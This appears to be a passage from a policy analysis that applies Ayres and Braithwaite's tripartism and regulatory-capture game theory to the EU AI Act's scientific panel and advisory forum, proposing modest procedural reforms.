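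Ayres and Braithwaite would choose the group best placed to challenge the regulator in each field, even if it is self-interested or isn't a charity. An association of car rental companies might be good at enforcing rules on the quality of cars, because its members buy so many of them. For general-purpose AI, the equivalent might be an association of businesses that build products on other companies' models. Its members understand the technology and have a commercial reason to complain about poor documentation. They have less reason to worry about a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, so a safety organisation would be a better choice for that risk.

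Legal rights are not enough for a group without money or expertise. Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to pay for technical advisers and lawyers where necessary. Braithwaite planned to study tripartism in nursing homes because he expected it to be hardest there. Elected residents' councils would help negotiate improvements after an inspection and could take a home to court. Residents can be too frail or afraid to complain, so a right they had to exercise alone would do little for them.

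### The game between a company and its regulator

Ayres and Braithwaite explain capture with a game that the political scientist John Scholz devised for pollution control. The company chooses whether to pursue the real aim of the rules or evade it, and the regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules flexibly or strictly. In Scholz's illustrative figures, each pair of choices removes a different amount of pollution and costs the company a different amount.

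| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 100 tons removed, at a cost of $2 million | 125 tons removed, at a cost of $4 million |
| **Company evades** | 50 tons removed, at a cost of $1 million | 75 tons removed, at a cost of $3 million |

The company saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. If they play only once, they therefore remove 75 tons for $3 million, although they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

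Repeated dealings between the regulator and a company can solve this problem. Under a strategy known as tit-for-tat, the regulator starts by being flexible, becomes strict if the company evades the rules, and relents once the company complies again. Evading the rules therefore saves the company money at first but leads to stricter enforcement later.

Whether that is enough depends on how much each side cares about the future. Let *T* be the payoff from exploiting the other side's cooperation, *R* the payoff when both cooperate, *P* the payoff when neither does, and *S* the payoff from being exploited. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Cooperation is stable when δ is greater than both (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*). With Scholz's figures, both fractions equal one half for the company and for the regulator, so cooperation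 can last if each side values a payoff in the next round more than half as much as the same payoff now.

Capture changes what the regulator wants. Ayres and Braithwaite represent this with a number, α, the weight the regulator gives to the company's interests. At 0, the regulator cares only about the public benefits of the rules, and at 1, it wants exactly what the company wants.

Some capture can be good. Suppose the regulator and the company each get 4 points if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If one exploits the other, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let α be the weight the regulator gives to the company's points, with 1 − α on its own. The regulator then values being strict with a cooperative company at 5 × (1 − α). If α is above 0.2, this is less than the 4 points from cooperating, so the regulator avoids making pointless demands. It values tolerating a company's cheating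 at 5 × α, which exceeds the 3 points from punishing the company only if α is above 0.6. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the regulator cooperates with honest companies but still punishes cheats.

An AI Office official is not harmfully captured if she lets a company replace an outdated safety test with a better one, but she would be if she accepted the old test knowing that the company had trained its model to pass it.

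### Why the groups must be able to enforce

If outside groups can enforce the law, a company gains little by winning over the regulator alone, because any of the groups can still take the company to court. The company would have to win over the regulator and every group, but its gain from breaking the rules would stay the same.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company saves €10 million by not complying. Winning over the regulator costs €2 million, as does winning over each group able to enforce the rules. The company could spend that money on lobbying, research grants or well-paid jobs as well as bribes.

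| Who can enforce | Cost of capture | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator only | €2 million | €8 million |
| The regulator and one group | €4 million | €6 million |
| The regulator and four groups | €10 million | Nothing |
| The regulator and five groups | €12 million | A loss of €2 million |

With five groups, capture is no longer profitable. But if the groups cannot enforce, the company only has to win over the regulator, so it still gains €8 million however many groups there are. The groups could protest, and the publicity might make the regulator harder to win over, but the cost of capturing it would have to rise fivefold, to €10 million, before the company stopped gaining.

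The cost of capture could be higher or lower than this. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that some campaigners cannot be bought, and one of them is enough to waste the money a company has spent on the others. But a company might be able to put the same pressure on several groups at once. If five organisations needed access to its models for their research, it could influence all of them by hinting that it might withdraw that access. A group that couldn't afford to go to court would also add little to the cost.

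### Contestable guardianship

A group that watches the regulator can itself be captured. Appointing a second group to watch the first would not solve this, because someone would then have to watch the second. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow their answer from the theory of contestable markets. In that theory, even a company with no competitors keeps its prices down if it fears that high prices would attract one.

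They call their version contestable guardianship. The state, or an umbrella body of interest groups, chooses one group to take part, and that group elects its negotiator. If the group becomes too friendly with the company, a rival group can try to take its place. If only the negotiator does, other members can stand against her. For either threat to work, members and rival groups must be able to find out what deals the negotiator has accepted.

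Braithwaite had seen something similar as head of the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations. In the early 1980s, the federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 product-standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the committee's drafts and minutes, so committee members knew that the federation might join later if they neglected consumers.

Ayres and Braithwaite expect most members to ignore their negotiator's reports most of the time. Their theory requires only that a few members read the reports and raise the alarm when something looks wrong.

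The requirement for rivals is harder to meet. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that few real markets are contestable, and the same may be true of AI oversight. Several consumer groups could argue about whether a chatbot misleads its users, but very few organisations can test whether the most capable models would help someone make a biological weapon. A new organisation would need years to recruit the staff and gain access to models. Contestable guardianship therefore seems better suited to problems users can see than to the severe risks the scientific panel was set up to study.

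### Objections to tripartism

**Outside groups can be captured too.** Ayres and Braithwaite reply that capturing several groups is expensive, and that capture is risky when rivals are waiting to replace a captured group. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they do not take seriously enough the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. This seems a fair criticism of their game-theory model. Their book recognises that people can come to believe that whatever is good for an industry is good for the country, even if nobody lobbies them. But adding another group does not help if it shares that belief with the regulator and the existing groups.

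**Some groups may be too zealous.** A campaigning organisation may attract more donations by fighting a company than by reaching a sensible agreement with it. Scholz studied 34 American states and found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and that weak enforcement may have caused the complaints. They also regard having only a right to complain as close to being excluded.

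The book also replies that exclusion itself makes groups zealous. In the game, a group that cannot tell whether a company is complying does best by always demanding strict enforcement. In Scholz's figures, this removes another 25 tons of pollution whether or not the company is honest. A group with full information can cooperate with honest companies and sue only those that cheat. The book cites trade union confederations in Australia and Sweden, which were powerful and generally preferred negotiation to conflict. These examples are encouraging, but such large organisations may have been moderate for other reasons.

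The book's evidence suggests that weakness is a more common problem than zeal. The book describes Joseph Rees's study of American workplaces where committees of workers and managers handled safety. The committees solved most problems quickly, including many that no regulation covered. In serious disputes, though, managers agreed only to what the regulations required, and some announced decisions without giving reasons.

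American environmental law has tested the enforcement part of tripartism on a larger scale. Seidenfeld and Nugent (2005) report in *The Friendship of the People* that almost every federal environmental statute since 1970 has let citizens sue polluters. They think a group's motives depend partly on who controls and funds it, an idea Seidenfeld developed earlier in *Empowering Stakeholders* (2000). People who live near a polluting factory may want the pollution stopped at any cost. An organisation whose salaries come from lawsuits may care more about the payments, and one that relies on a large membership may want publicity.

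Seidenfeld and Nugent argue that if such groups controlled enforcement, they could force companies to follow rules to the letter at enormous cost, or demand side payments that do nothing for the public. But they don't conclude that citizens should lose the right to sue. Without the threat of citizen suits, officials who are short of staff or under pressure from industry may agree to deals that are too lenient. Seidenfeld and Nugent therefore object to giving groups too much control, but they share the basic worry behind tripartism.

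**These groups are not elected.** Ayres and Braithwaite would give the role only to democratically run groups and take it away from those that lose public support. In *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law*, law professor Miriam Seifter finds that interest groups are seldom transparent, and that the most effective lobbyists tend to involve their members less or have no members at all. Requiring internal elections could therefore exclude some of the most capable groups. For example, a small research organisation funded by a foundation may know a great deal about AI safety but have no members who could vote out its director.

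A less demanding rule might be better for AI, such as requiring a group to publish its funding and explain whom it speaks for. This would help others judge whether the group deserved the role, though it would not make the group representative.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that involving a third party can slow regulation down, but argue that leaving groups out can cause worse delays. Suppose a company and its regulator agree on a plan and the company buys the equipment. An environmental group then hears about the plan and campaigns against it until the regulator demands something else, so the company pays twice. It is hard to say how often involving the group earlier would prevent this. Seidenfeld and Nugent note that negotiations over settlements can last for years and leave few records, so it is difficult to tell whether citizens' participation improves them.

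The most serious objection to using tripartism for the most capable AI models is that groups could leak secrets. Ayres and Braithwaite's definition gives every member of the group all the regulator's information, with no exception for trade secrets. That may be acceptable for a report on a factory's fire exits, but not for instructions on how to get round a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. They accept that a third party can make the other two less willing to talk openly, and suggest allowing private discussions, provided that everyone can comment on the resulting agreement. An AI version would need much stricter limits, such as letting only a few vetted members of the group read the files and giving the rest a redacted summary.

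### How the panel and the forum compare

The table compares the two EU bodies with the simplest version of tripartism.

| | Tripartism | Scientific panel | Advisory forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Everything the regulator has, for all members of the group | Documents that the Commission agrees to demand for the panel, for up to three members | Whatever officials choose to present |
| **Negotiation** | A seat whenever the regulator and a company make a deal | No seat, but members can advise the AI Office | No seat, but the Commission must consult the forum on some matters concerning standards |
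| **Enforcement** | The same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator | An alert that the AI Office must evaluate but can close | None |
| **Choice of representatives** | The state or an umbrella body chooses a group, which elects its negotiator | The Commission appoints every member | The Commission appoints 174 of the 179 members, and members elect the co-chairs |
| **Contestability** | Rivals can compete for the role at any time | Outsiders can apply when terms end, and the Commission decides | Outsiders can apply when terms end, and the Commission decides |

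The panel comes closest to tripartism on information, but it still falls well short because most members cannot read the documents obtained for it. In Ayres and Braithwaite's game, a group without information does best by attacking every company. With poor information, the panel's scientists seem more likely to issue too few alerts than too many, because they would not want to put their names to a warning that turned out to be wrong.

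Neither body has a right to take part when the Commission negotiates with a company. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider of a model. If the model poses systemic risk and the provider offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Tripartism would open this kind of deal to outsiders. Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult the panel or the forum first, although the Commission could ask panel members for advice.

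Under the US Clean Air Act, officials must publish most proposed settlements at least 30 days before they become final, and can withdraw from them after reading the comments, as Seidenfeld and Nugent describe. As a compromise, the Commission could do the same with a provider's proposed commitments, so that outsiders could point out weaknesses without taking part in confidential talks. It would have to remove details that could help attackers before publishing them.

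Under tripartism, any group with the right to enforce can act alone, so a company has to win over all of them. A qualified alert needs 31 of the panel's 60 votes, so the company would only have to persuade 30 members not to support it. It could also ignore the panel and concentrate on the AI Office, which can close the alert. In the €10 million illustration, the panel may make the AI Office more expensive to win over, but the company still doesn't have to win over anyone else.

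Ayres and Braithwaite think that public-interest groups achieve more by negotiating early than by suing later, but that regulators take these groups seriously in negotiations only because the groups could sue. The panel had some early influence through the questions its members contributed for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could not have sent those questions itself.

Ayres and Braithwaite also allow the state to choose the group, so the Commission's choice of members is only a partial departure from the theory. But in their model the group then elects its own negotiator, and others can campaign to replace the group. Nobody can campaign to replace a member of the scientific panel. Panel members are supposed to follow the evidence, which might be difficult if a public campaign could remove them.

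That argument doesn't apply to the forum, whose members are there to represent interests. If a consumer group on the forum became too friendly with AI companies, a rival could apply for its seat in 2028. To make a good case, the rival would need to know which positions the group had taken. Publishing the forum's opinions with the names of the organisations that supported them would make the seats easier to contest without revealing any company's secrets.

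The main difference is that the AI Act separates expertise from representation. The panel's experts, who answer to no outside group, can start a review, but the forum's members, who speak for consumers, workers and companies, cannot. Under tripartism, one group would both represent people and be able to act for them, with experts to help it. Suppose a disability organisation on the forum finds that a widely used model gives dangerous medical advice to people with epilepsy. It knows who is at risk and why the problem matters, but it has to persuade panel members to take up the case, and they may be busy with cases about cyberattacks.

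### Whether this is a failure or a different purpose

On one reading, the Act offers a weak form of tripartism. It brings in outsiders but leaves nearly every important decision with the Commission. If officials become too close to companies, the panel and the forum can object, but neither can enforce the law itself.

On the other reading, lawmakers were trying to address the risk that officials might not know enough to recognise a dangerous model. Such officials need advisers who understand the technology and whom they can trust with secrets. They might be less willing to confide in those advisers if the advisers had a right to sue.

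The second reading explains the panel better. It accounts for the limits on members' ties to industry, the paid tasks and the close contact with the AI Office, none of which would make much sense for a body meant to compete with the regulator. It explains the forum less well, since much of the forum's value comes from hearing people the rules affect. The forum gives those people little influence over enforcement by almost any standard.

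The second reading does not remove the worry about capture either, because ignorance and capture are connected. If the AI Office had to rely on companies to explain their own test results, the companies could mislead it without winning over any officials. Independent scientists make that harder, so the panel provides some protection. It provides much less if officials understand a risk but do not want to confront the company, because they can close the panel's alert.

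Judging the Act only against the full theory would also be unfair, because Ayres and Braithwaite did not think tripartism was ready to put into practice and called for experiments to find out where it works. They hoped only that consumer representatives on technical committees would be "credible watchdogs", not equal partners. The panel could meet that lower standard if it showed it was willing to send an alert the AI Office did not want. The forum would find this harder, because it probably cannot choose the subjects of its formal opinions.

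A modest change to the panel's rules of procedure would bring the Act closer to tripartism without giving anyone a right to sue. The rules could require a few members to read any evidence the forum sent about a particular model and reply within a month, leaving out anything confidential. The disability organisation would then have a reliable way to reach people who could start an alert. The panel would also be slightly easier to hold to account, since the forum would know which warnings the panel had declined to pursue.
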